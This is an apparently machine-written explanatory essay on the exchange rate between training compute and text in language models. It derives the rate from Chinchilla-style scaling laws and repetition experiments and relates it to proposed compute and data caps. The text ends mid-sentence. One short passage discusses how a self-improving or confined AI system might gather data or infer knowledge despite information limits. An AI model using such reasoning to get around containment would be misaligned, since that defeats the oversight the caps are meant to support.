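# How much compute substitutes for data in training language models, and what that implies for capping only one of them

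## What the exchange rate is and why a cap raises the question

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Training one takes computation, done on specialised chips, and a large body of text. More of either usually yields a better model, and because training runs are expensive, researchers have measured the gains in some detail. Their measurements also bear on how far a developer could make up the shortfall with more text if a treaty or regulator limited only computation, or with more computation if it limited only text.

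Most proposals of this kind limit computation, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is a good target for regulation because it helps governments see who is building what and enforce prohibitions. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to develop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the same ceiling for training runs. Other proposals limit information, sometimes for the AI system itself rather than for its developer. For example, Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, suggested "knowledge metering", which means controlling what a system takes in while it learns.

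The usual objection to capping one resource is that developers can substitute another. A developer short of chips can look for better text, and one short of text can use chips to train on the same text again or to have a model write more. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against compute limits on the grounds that better data, optimisation and architectures can raise a model's abilities without extra compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that synthetic data (text or other examples generated by a model) makes regulation of data "unlikely to be a panacea". People who favour caps concede some of this. Miotti's treaty provides for a yearly review of the compute ceiling, on the expectation that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms.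 The essay Keep the Future Human closes one route around a compute cap by counting a larger model's training compute towards a smaller model's total when the larger model supplies the smaller one's training data.

Better algorithms complicate the objection because they reduce the compute, the data, or both that a given result requires, rather than trading one for the other. Compute and data substitute for each other, in the strict sense, only when the recipe stays fixed. The recipe is the full training method, from the model's architecture to its training schedule.

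Some writers doubt that compute can substitute for data at all. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, modelled an AI system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with prior beliefs and revises them by a fixed rule as observations arrive. Such a system can revise its beliefs more accurately, until it follows the rule exactly, and it can work faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It has no sound way to improve its prior beliefs without evidence, so any further improvement requires better data from the outside world. Benthall concluded that regulators of computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms. Commenters on the forum post that presented the paper replied that a ceiling on self-improvement is little comfort if it lies far above human ability. They were right, and similarly, knowing that compute can replace some data,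 or cannot replace all of it, settles very little until someone measures how much data it can replace and how much compute that takes.

### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count, N, is the usual measure of its size. Developers split text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The number of unique tokens, U, is the length in tokens of the text available for training. An epoch is one full pass over that text, so a model trained for R epochs processes D = RU tokens in total.

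Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Each parameter accounts for about six operations per token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training procedure works out how to correct it:

C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the 10²⁴ ceiling. The developer could use the same compute to train once on 20 billion unique tokens or four times on 5 billion. A cap on data would presumably apply to the number of unique tokens, which is four times smaller in the second case.

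Loss is the model's average error in predicting held-out text, which is text it did not see in training. A lower loss is better. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a loss of about 3.0 and represents the same uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

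### How researchers fit a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. Researchers derive one by training many small models, recording the loss of each, and fitting the formula's constants to the results. For *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. A developer can use the fitted formula to forecast the loss of a much larger model and dataset before paying for the training run. The forecast's accuracy depends on the trend continuing at that scale.

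The best-known formula of this kind is the Chinchilla formula of 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the loss added when the model is too small, and the term with D is the loss added when there is too little training text. The formula treats every token as new. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the formula's published constants fitted the original data poorly and had implausibly narrow error margins.

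### The exchange rate at constant loss

Fix a loss, and many combinations of compute and unique text will reach it. The exchange rate describes movement along that set of combinations. It is the percentage of extra compute needed to keep the loss constant when unique data fall by one per cent:

exchange rate = −(d ln C / d ln U), with L held constant

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer with 20 billion tokens gives up one per cent of them, or 200 million, and needs two per cent more compute to get back to the old loss. The exchange rate is 2, and the extra 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP have replaced 200 million tokens. At this rate, a developer who gives up one per cent of the compute needs half a per cent more text.

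All this assumes that the developer uses the compute sensibly. Lovelace and colleagues limited themselves to 500 million unique tokens and chose model size and epochs by the Chinchilla formula, counting repeated tokens as new. With 10¹⁹ FLOP they reached a perplexity of 18.95. With twice the compute and the same text, perplexity worsened to 20.44. Training a larger model for fewer epochs with the doubled compute lowered it to 17.73. Any published exchange rate is therefore specific to the training recipe used to measure it, and a poor recipe will make data look harder to replace than it is.

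### Substitutes and complements

A wheat farmer who loses a tenth of the land can keep the harvest steady by using more fertiliser. Making up for the next tenth takes more fertiliser than the first did, and below some acreage no amount is enough. Economists call such inputs complements. Gas and electricity for heating are substitutes, because the farmer can give up gas entirely and use more electricity.

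The elasticity of substitution, σ, puts a number on the difference. It measures how fast the exchange rate worsens as one input becomes scarce. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains the idea with a standard formula for economic output from capital and labour. With compute and data in their place, and equal weights, it reads

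Y = [½C^ρ + ½U^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If ρ is negative, the scarce input limits output, however much of the other input is added. The table shows, for two made-up cases, how much compute is needed to keep output at its starting level as the data shrink. Both cases start with one unit of compute and one of data.

| Data remaining | Compute needed if σ = 0.5 (complements) | Compute needed if σ = 2 (substitutes) |
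|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| 60% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 55% | 5.50 | 1.58 |
| 50% | no amount is enough | 1.67 |
| 0% | no amount is enough | 4.00 |

At the starting point, the exchange rate is exactly 1 in both cases. After a fifth of the data is removed, the amounts of compute required still differ by less than a tenth. An experimenter who stayed in that region could easily mistake one case for the other, yet a strict data cap would stop the developer in the complements case and only cost money in the substitutes case. Predicting the effect of a cap therefore requires knowing how the exchange rate changes far from present practice, not just its value at one point, however well measured.

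A scaling law can serve as a production function, with low loss as the product. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a formula that adds a compute term and a data term to a floor, the loss that can't be reduced. Unlimited compute removes the compute term but leaves the data term unchanged, so the two inputs are complements. The Chinchilla formula has the same form, with parameter count in place of compute, so by the same reasoning parameters and data are complements.

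That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Any formula that adds a separate shrinking penalty for each input makes the inputs complements, whatever constants the fit produces, so what happens at infinite compute follows from the choice of formula. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* adds that no amount of compute can extract information that the dataset does not contain. That is true, but the ceiling in the formula is how much one training method gets out of a dataset, which may be much less than the dataset contains.

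If compute and data are substitutes, a cap on one sends developers to the other and mostly just raises their costs. A policymaker who wanted progress to come through compute, because few actors can afford it and large projects give some warning, could also easily steer developers toward it by making it cheaper. If the two are complements, cheaper compute makes data more valuable, and developers will want more of both.

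Capping one of two complementary inputs holds back the result, but it can leave an overhang, a stock of the uncapped input that is of little use while the cap lasts. If a compute cap holds for ten years while good text accumulates, and then fails, developers can use the whole stock at once. The more strongly the two inputs complement each other, the better the cap works while it lasts and the larger the jump afterwards.

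Ordinary economic data are a poor guide to σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate it for a related pair of inputs, research compute and researchers' labour, using a few years of records from four AI firms. One specification gave 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. Another gave −0.10, effectively zero, which would mean neither can replace the other at all. Training experiments have an advantage because the researcher can vary either compute or text while holding the other fixed.

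### Loss, capability and running systems

Those experiments hold loss constant, which is not the same as holding capability constant. Lovelace and colleagues also scored their models on 19 language tasks, with lower scores better. In one comparison, at 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, changing the model size and number of epochs cut perplexity from 20.44 to 19.34 but slightly worsened the task score, from 1.38 to 1.40. The model with the lowest perplexity in that group still had the best task score, so loss was a fair but imperfect guide to capability.

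An average over all text can also hide the abilities that matter most to a regulator. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* stresses that a model's abilities, including dangerous ones in biology, are closely tied to the type of data it is trained on. Removing a small set of pathogen data might take away a dangerous ability while barely changing the average loss. Extra compute that restored the average would not necessarily restore the ability. Capability is also an imperfect proxy for risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, and training compute is a less direct one.

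The curves also describe a choice developers make before training, when they pick a model size and a body of text. An AI system that is already running can either compute for longer on the data it has or gather more, and how hard it is to gather more depends on its surroundings, as Benthall noted. One commenter on his post thought that strict limits on data would slow a self-improving system, but that a system with internet access would have far more data than it could process.

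It is harder to say how much a confined system could work out for itself. Drexler argued that some knowledge cannot be inferred, such as the vocabulary of Chinese from sources that contain no language. But for informal knowledge of the world, he thought the extent of possible inference "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also warns that a strong AI may infer a lot even when its information is limited. Scaling laws do not measure how much compute that kind of inference would take.

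Keep the Future Human would therefore limit training and operation separately, for example with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and another of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running the finished system. In 1.2 seconds, a system running at the operating limit could use as much compute as it took to train the 1-billion-parameter model above.

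## The rate implied by single-pass scaling formulas

The easiest way to estimate the exchange rate is to derive it from an existing scaling law. The best-known laws describe single-pass training, in which the model is trained on each token once, so the number of training tokens equals the number of unique tokens (D = U). A developer who runs short of text can then use compute to make up the shortfall only by training a larger model. The exchange rate therefore depends on how much larger the model must be for each token given up, and how much compute the extra size requires.

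A fitted scaling formula predicts loss from model size and the amount of training text. The exchange rate between compute and data follows from the slope of the curves along which predicted loss is constant.

### Two measurements of the loss surface

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on a web dataset of about 22 billion tokens. They recorded the loss throughout each run and fitted one formula to all the learning curves:

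L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

N_c and S_c are fitted constants, and S is the number of parameter updates, which stands in for the amount of text processed. The formula has no floor E because the paper reports no sign that its models were approaching one. A standard run processed about 131 billion tokens, nearly six passes over the dataset, so the runs were not strictly single-pass. The paper still treats the text as unlimited because almost none of the models overfitted.

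In their fits, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73, while the text it needed grew only as C^0.27. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". They also noticed that this trend could not continue, because at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the loss they predicted for efficient training fell below the lowest loss achievable with so little text.

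Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer using more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the compute-optimal split, the division between model size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given compute, in three ways. First, they picked out the best model at each level of compute from a large set of training curves, and found that the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50. Second, they trained models of many sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, and took the size at its minimum as the best, which gave C^0.49. Third, they fitted the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to all the final losses together, which gave C^0.46.

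With ten times the compute, then, a developer should use about three times the parameters and three times the training tokens, whereas the earlier advice was 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

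### Why they disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Training normally ends with a lower rate, which reduces the loss. The earlier runs all followed a schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens, so a loss measured early in a run came from a model whose rate was still high, and it was higher than the loss a short run with its own schedule would have reached. This made training on little text look less effective than it is. They also point out that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

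Two later papers gave other explanations for the gap between the 2020 and 2022 results. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 result and traced it to three causes: the compute count left out the model's last layer, the warm-up at the start of training was too long for small models, and the optimizer settings did not change with model size. Correcting these brought close agreement with the 2022 result. Careful decay of the learning rate was not essential, which counts against the explanation from Hoffmann's team. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributed much of the gap to leaving embedding parameters (the table that turns each token into numbers) out of N, combined with the small scale of the experiments.

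Arithmetic on the 2020 set-up makes both points plausible. A small two-layer model had about 390,000 parameters by the official count, which excluded another 6.4 million in the embedding table. A 48-layer model had 1.5 billion by the same count and only 80 million in the table. Leaving out the table makes small models look far smaller than they are, so the best size appears to grow faster with compute than it does. The warm-up lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters would have finished training before the warm-up ended.

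The 2020 advice on how to divide a compute budget is therefore outdated, but what the same fits imply about replacing data with compute has held up better, as the comparison below shows.

### Refitting the Chinchilla formula

Of the methods used in 2022, the formula matters most here because it covers combinations of model size and amount of text far from the optimum. However, its published constants wrongly implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20 and the other two methods agreed with 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* traces the error to two causes. The fitting program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. The 2022 paper then rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a dataset of 100 billion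 tokens.

The replication recovered 245 of the original runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published plot, set aside five that fitted badly, and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This puts the optimum back at around 20 tokens per parameter. Each exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, which makes the optimum uncertain at large scale. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, *Chinchilla Scaling* gives a range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

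The parabolas have since been criticised too. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated noise-free losses from a known formula and fitted parabolas to them in the usual way. The parabolas put the optimum in the wrong place whenever the exponents α and β differed, because the true curve of loss against model size at fixed compute is lopsided, and a symmetrical curve fitted to it has its lowest point slightly to one side. The error grows with extrapolation if the sampled model sizes are also off-centre by an amount that increases with the budget.

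Fitting parabolas to the published data for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, overstated the optimal number of tokens by about 60 per cent compared with fitting the formula directly. At the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, following the parabolas would waste 6.5 per cent of the budget, or about $1.4 million. The waste is small because the loss surface is flat near the optimum. That flatness also determines how much compute is needed to replace lost data. A developer who had planned by the parabolas could lose a third of the text and need slightly less compute than before, because the smaller dataset would be closer to the true optimum.

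### Deriving the exchange rate

The Chinchilla formula adds a size term, A/N^α, and a data term, B/D^β, to a floor, E. The sum of the size and data terms is the reducible loss.

If the developer gives up one per cent of the text, the data term rises by β per cent. If the developer makes the model one per cent larger, the size term falls by α per cent. To keep the loss constant, the two changes must cancel, so the model has to grow by

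(β × data term) / (α × size term) per cent

A larger model costs more compute per token, but there are now one per cent fewer tokens to process. Since C = 6ND, the saving comes straight off the bill:

d ln C / d ln D = 1 − (β × data term) / (α × size term)

The exchange rate is this quantity with the sign reversed:

exchange rate = (β × data term) / (α × size term) − 1

At the compute-optimal point, the two products are equal and the exchange rate is zero. This is the point where the developer reaches a given loss with the least compute, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so replacing the first one per cent of text takes almost no extra compute. As the text shrinks, the data term grows, and the size term has to shrink to keep the loss the same. Both changes raise the exchange rate, so each further one per cent of text takes more compute to replace.

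There is a point at which the data term alone takes up the whole reducible loss. The size term would then have to be zero, which would take an infinitely large model. This amount of text is the data floor for the given loss. At the optimum the data term is a share α/(α + β) of the reducible loss, and it grows as D^−β when the text shrinks, so the floor is

D_floor / D_optimal = (α / (α + β))^(1/β)

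The constants A, B and E have dropped out, and with them most of the trouble in the fitting. B, for example, has a standard error of 1,293 on an estimate of 2,085. The cost at any fraction f of the optimal data also depends on the exponents alone:

C / C_optimal = f × [(α + β − α f^−β) / β]^(−1/α)

### What it costs to give up text

A convenient starting point is 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train Gopher and Chinchilla. By the refitted formula, the lowest loss possible with that compute is 1.974, reached by a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The floor E makes up 1.817 of this loss, and the remaining 0.157 is reducible, with 0.081 from the size term and 0.077 from the data term.

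Halving the text raises the data term to 0.099. To hold the loss at 1.974, the size term must fall to 0.058, and because the exponent is only about a third, this takes a model 2.5 times as large. This larger model trains on half the tokens, so compute rises by a factor of 1.26. The same calculation for other amounts of text gives the following.

| Share of optimal text | Tokens | Parameters needed | Compute, relative to optimum | Exchange rate | Tokens per parameter |
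|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 trillion | 72 billion | 1.00 | 0 | 18 |
| 75% | 1.00 trillion | 100 billion | 1.03 | 0.24 | 10 |
| 50% | 664 billion | 182 billion | 1.26 | 0.78 | 3.7 |
| One third | 443 billion | 449 billion | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 332 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.3 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 266 billion | 4.5 trillion | 12 | 6.6 | 0.06 |
| One sixth | 221 billion | 32 trillion | 75 | 15 | 0.007 |
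| 14.0% | 186 billion | no size is enough | unlimited | infinite | – |

A developer who loses a quarter of the text needs three per cent more compute, which might go unnoticed among the other uncertainties of a training run. Cutting the text from a quarter of the original amount to a sixth multiplies the compute needed by more than 17.

The floor on text depends on the target loss, so a developer who accepts a worse model needs less text. The floor also limits how far compute alone can lower the loss when the supply of text is fixed. Suppose a developer has only enough text for a given compute-optimal run. With unlimited compute and ever larger models, the developer could approach, but not go below, the loss that compute-optimal training reaches with 7.1 times as much text and 56 times as much compute as that run.

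Once a developer has the optimal amount of text, more text of the same quality cannot reduce training compute, because the optimum already uses the least compute for its loss. Beyond that point the data term is small, the ratio in the formula drops below one, and d ln C / d ln D becomes positive. A developer who doubles the text and keeps the loss constant can shrink the model by 43 per cent, but training it takes 15 per cent more compute. With four times the text, it takes 59 per cent more. A developer who wants to save training compute will therefore leave the surplus text unused, so its exchange rate is zero.

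Developers often train past the optimum because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Czech and colleagues describe this as the usual plan for small and medium-sized production models, while the largest models still tend to stay near the optimum. A developer who planned to train on twice the optimal amount of text can lose half of it and need less training compute, but the resulting model costs more to run.

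### How far the fits agree

The exponents 0.3478 and 0.3658 come from one fit to one set of experiments. Other fits imply different compute requirements, so the table below repeats the calculation for each. The row for Kaplan and colleagues uses their learning-curve formula, which has the same two-term form but with updates in place of tokens.

| Fit | Size and data exponents | Compute at half the text | At a quarter | At a sixth | Data floor |
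|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.077, 0.76 | 1.29 | 3.8 | 15 | 4% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34, 0.28 | 1.21 | 3.1 | 17 | 12% |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, five runs dropped | 0.3478, 0.3658 | 1.26 | 4.3 | 75 | 14% |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, all runs | 0.345, 0.452 | 1.30 | 6.0 | about 1,100 | 16% |
| Czech and colleagues | 0.3511, 0.4587 | 1.31 | 6.4 | about 6,600 | 16% |

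By all five formulas, a developer with half the text needs between 21 and 31 per cent more compute. This holds even for the 2020 fit, whose advice on dividing a budget was far off. Kaplan and colleagues, who made that fit, also reported that a model 2.2 times the optimal size needs 45 per cent fewer updates but 20 per cent more compute. For the same saving in text, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives 18 per cent more compute.

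At a quarter of the text, the estimates differ by a factor of two. At a sixth, they range from 15 to several thousand, because a sixth is very close to the floor under some fits and well above it under others. The last three rows use the same experiments and differ only in which runs they include and how they weigh the errors. So the formulas support a fairly firm figure for losing half the text, but no figure for losing five sixths of it, only the judgement that making up for the loss would take a very large amount of extra compute.

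The 4 per cent floor in the top row deserves little weight. It is a percentage of a different optimum, one that already used comparatively little text at large scale, and Kaplan and colleagues warned against trusting their equation for models much larger than the optimal size. The percentages in the other rows are also uncertain, because the optimum itself is uncertain. For a given amount of compute, the optimal amount of text is about three times larger if the best ratio is 40 tokens per parameter than if it is 4. A developer who believes they have half the optimal text may therefore have all of it, or not much more than the floor.

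### Size and text as complements

For model size and text, the Chinchilla formula gives this elasticity of substitution:

σ = (1 + k) / (1 + β + (1 + α)k), where k = (β × data term) / (α × size term)

With the refitted exponents, the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.73 when text is plentiful and 0.74 both at the optimum and near the data floor. Because σ is below 1, as it must be in any formula of this form, model size and text are complements. The exponents come from the experiments, and they are small enough to keep σ fairly close to 1, which is why the developer can give up half the text with so little extra compute.

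Compute is harder to substitute for text than model size is, because processing each token also takes compute. The elasticity of substitution between compute and text is zero at the compute-optimal amount of text, where adding text saves no compute. It rises to 0.44 at half that amount and approaches 0.74 only near the minimum amount of text that can reach the same loss.

### What the calculation assumes

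These estimates assume that the Chinchilla formula has the right shape. Czech and colleagues make the same assumption and name several rival formulas, some of which would bend the contour lines differently. The shape is least certain for models trained on very little text for their size. *Chinchilla Scaling* excluded the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all under 0.4, and some of their losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of other models trained with similar compute. Nobody has established why. Every row of the table from a quarter of the text downward is also below 0.4 tokens per parameter. If the excluded runs were typical, a developer training in a single pass would do worse there than the table suggests, and keeping them in the fit does raise the estimate of the compute needed.

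The table also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, from a largest model of about 16 billion parameters to one of 32 trillion. The formula contains nothing that would make a larger model worse, so it cannot represent overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text and does less well on new text. Lovelace and colleagues found that larger models overfit sooner when the text repeats.

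For a developer short of text, the most important assumption is that no token is repeated. Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models on less than one epoch and left repetition to later work. Their formula therefore covers only one way of using compute to make up for missing text, which is to train a larger model. A developer with 332 billion tokens would be unlikely to build a model of 1.2 trillion parameters before trying a second pass over the same tokens.

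## Experiments that repeat the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested how much those extra passes help. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, and varied how many of the tokens were new. In the largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion tokens once, and an identical model trained on 44 billion tokens four times. Both used the same compute, and the second model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher. In a similar comparison with 4.2-billion-parameter models, making up to about four passes over the data made no significant difference to the average score on 19 language tasks.

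At this scale the loss falls very slowly as text is added, so a difference of half a per cent corresponds to a substantial amount of text. According to the single-pass formula in the same paper, the 8.7-billion-parameter model would have reached the slightly higher loss after one pass over roughly 150 billion tokens. The roughly 134 billion repeated tokens therefore lowered the loss about as much as 105 billion fresh ones would have, making each repeated token worth roughly 0.8 of a fresh one.

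Much heavier repetition also helped when text was very scarce. With only 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as a compute-optimal single pass. This took about 7,000 times the compute and cut the loss by more than half.

### The effective-data formula

To predict such results, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of training tokens with an "effective" number, D′. This is the number of fresh tokens that would have had the same effect:

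D′ = U × [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R\*))]

The formula assumes that each repeat of a token teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the repeat before. The constant R\* sets how slowly the value decays, and its fitted value is 15.4. For four epochs, the exponent is −3/15.4 and the bracket comes to 1 + 15.4 × 0.177, so the text is worth about 3.7 passes over fresh text. Sixteen epochs are worth about 10.6. As the number of epochs grows without limit, the exponential term vanishes and the total approaches 1 + R\*, or 16.4.

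They applied a similar discount, with a smaller constant of 5.3, to parameters beyond the number that is compute-optimal for the unique text.

The constant has little effect on the value of a few epochs, but it almost entirely determines the ceiling. The table gives the result for four fits.

| Fit | R\* | 4 epochs are worth | 16 epochs are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, discounting text and parameters | 15.4 | 3.7 passes | 10.6 | 16.4 |
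| The same, discounting text only | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, refitting those experiments, text only | 23.8 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 24.8 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, their own experiments, text only | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

The fits with constants of 2.9 and 23.8 use the same formula and largely the same training runs. They differ mainly in the single-pass baseline. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted theirs to results published by Hoffmann's team, and Lovelace and colleagues found that it explained only 71 per cent of the variation among the single-pass runs in the newer experiments. A baseline fitted to those runs explained 99 per cent. The value of a repeat is estimated from the gap between a repeated run and the baseline, so an error in the baseline directly affects R\*.

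The formula also allows further epochs to add little or nothing, but never to raise the predicted loss. Further epochs sometimes did raise the loss in the experiments, for example in models trained for 44 epochs, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out the runs they could identify as harmed before fitting the constants. The ceiling of 16.4 passes therefore describes repetition without overfitting, which a developer who trained for 50 epochs should not expect.

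### When more epochs raise the loss

Lovelace and colleagues treated overfitting as a separate cost. In their formula, repeated tokens count in full towards reducing the data term, and a penalty grows alongside. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P(R−1)N/U

The penalty is zero for a single pass. It grows with extra epochs and with parameters per unique token, which matches the observation that large models overfit sooner. P is a constant that measures how prone a training recipe is to overfitting.

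A more flexible version replaces the last term with P(R−1)^δ(N/U^γ)^κ. With the fitted exponents, doubling the extra epochs roughly triples the penalty, and doubling the model size multiplies it by about 2.5. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million tokens, the penalty is 0.135, with an uncertainty of about a tenth.

The simple version explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss across their own runs that repeated text, compared with 99 per cent for the flexible version and 58 per cent for the effective-data formula. On the experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues, which were not used to design the simple version, it explained 94 per cent and the effective-data formula 84 per cent.

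A formula that fits existing runs well can still lead to poor settings for a new one, so Lovelace and colleagues used each formula to choose a model size and number of epochs for the same text and compute. They then trained the resulting models and compared their perplexities.

| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla formula | Effective-data formula | Overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 280M parameters, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
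| 500 million, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

The formula with the penalty performed better each time because it specified a larger model and fewer epochs. Its advantage was small at 10¹⁹ FLOP and large at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The formula did less well with more compute. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, it gave a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs, which reached a perplexity of 23.13, slightly worse than the 22.90 reached with half the compute. With 500 million tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a 5-billion-parameter model reached 18.16, against 17.73 for the smaller run in the table. Either extra compute had stopped helping, or the formula was giving model sizes that were too large. Both models were much larger than any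 used to fit it. Repeating the tests with ten times the usual weight decay, which discourages overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero, gave much lower perplexities, so the training settings caused at least part of the limit.

### Measuring the value of a repeated token

The studies above infer the value of repetition from a formula fitted to many runs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, read it off measured curves instead. For each model size they trained single-pass models on many different amounts of text. They could then take the loss of a repeated run and look up how many fresh tokens, U_eq, would have given the same loss. The value of a repeated token is

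(U_eq − U) / (D − U)

The ratio is the number of fresh tokens the repeats replaced divided by the number of repeated tokens. A value of 1 means repeats were as good as new text.

One of their models, with 59 million parameters, went through 25 billion tokens twice and reached the loss that 46.2 billion fresh tokens would have given. The second pass therefore replaced 21.2 billion fresh tokens, a value of 0.85 per repeated token. Even a direct measurement like this is imprecise when the loss curve is flat. Shifting the measured loss by 0.002 bits per byte, about the difference that they regarded as too small to resolve, moves the value anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12. (Bits per byte is the loss per unit of raw text rather than per token; it was about 1.03 for this model.)

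Their main experiment covered five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one at every training length. After that, how fast the value fell depended heavily on training length. By eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth zero or less with 5 training tokens per parameter, but still about 0.65 of a fresh one with 300.

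Chai and Xiong summarised this by the number of epochs at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one:

R_c ≈ 2.7 (D/N)^0.24

This puts the half-value point at about 5.5 epochs for 20 training tokens per parameter and 10.6 for 300, and model size hardly changes either figure. The effective-data formula, with its constant of 15.4, puts it at about 25 epochs regardless of model and training length, which is more than four times as late at 20 tokens per parameter and more than twice as late at 300. The two approaches give nearly the same result for the second epoch.

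Compared with a run of the same length on fresh text, repetition raised the loss by about 0.0203 z^1.07 bits per byte. Here z = (R−1)N/U, where R is the number of epochs, N is the model size including the embedding table, and U is the amount of unique text. The same combination appears in the simple overfitting penalty, and Chai and Xiong arrived at it with a different optimizer and dataset.

They also confirmed that the effective-data approach fails under heavy repetition. In any formula of that type, repeats can at worst be useless, leaving the loss where one pass would have left it. Of the 80 repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same amount of text, 21 ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

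### A ceiling that falls with model size

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the effective-data formula but let its ceiling vary. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that repetition reached its limit sooner in larger models and when there was more unique text per parameter. Their fit is

R\* = K (U/N)^−0.42 N^−0.41, with ln K = 10.93

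For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens, this works out as follows:

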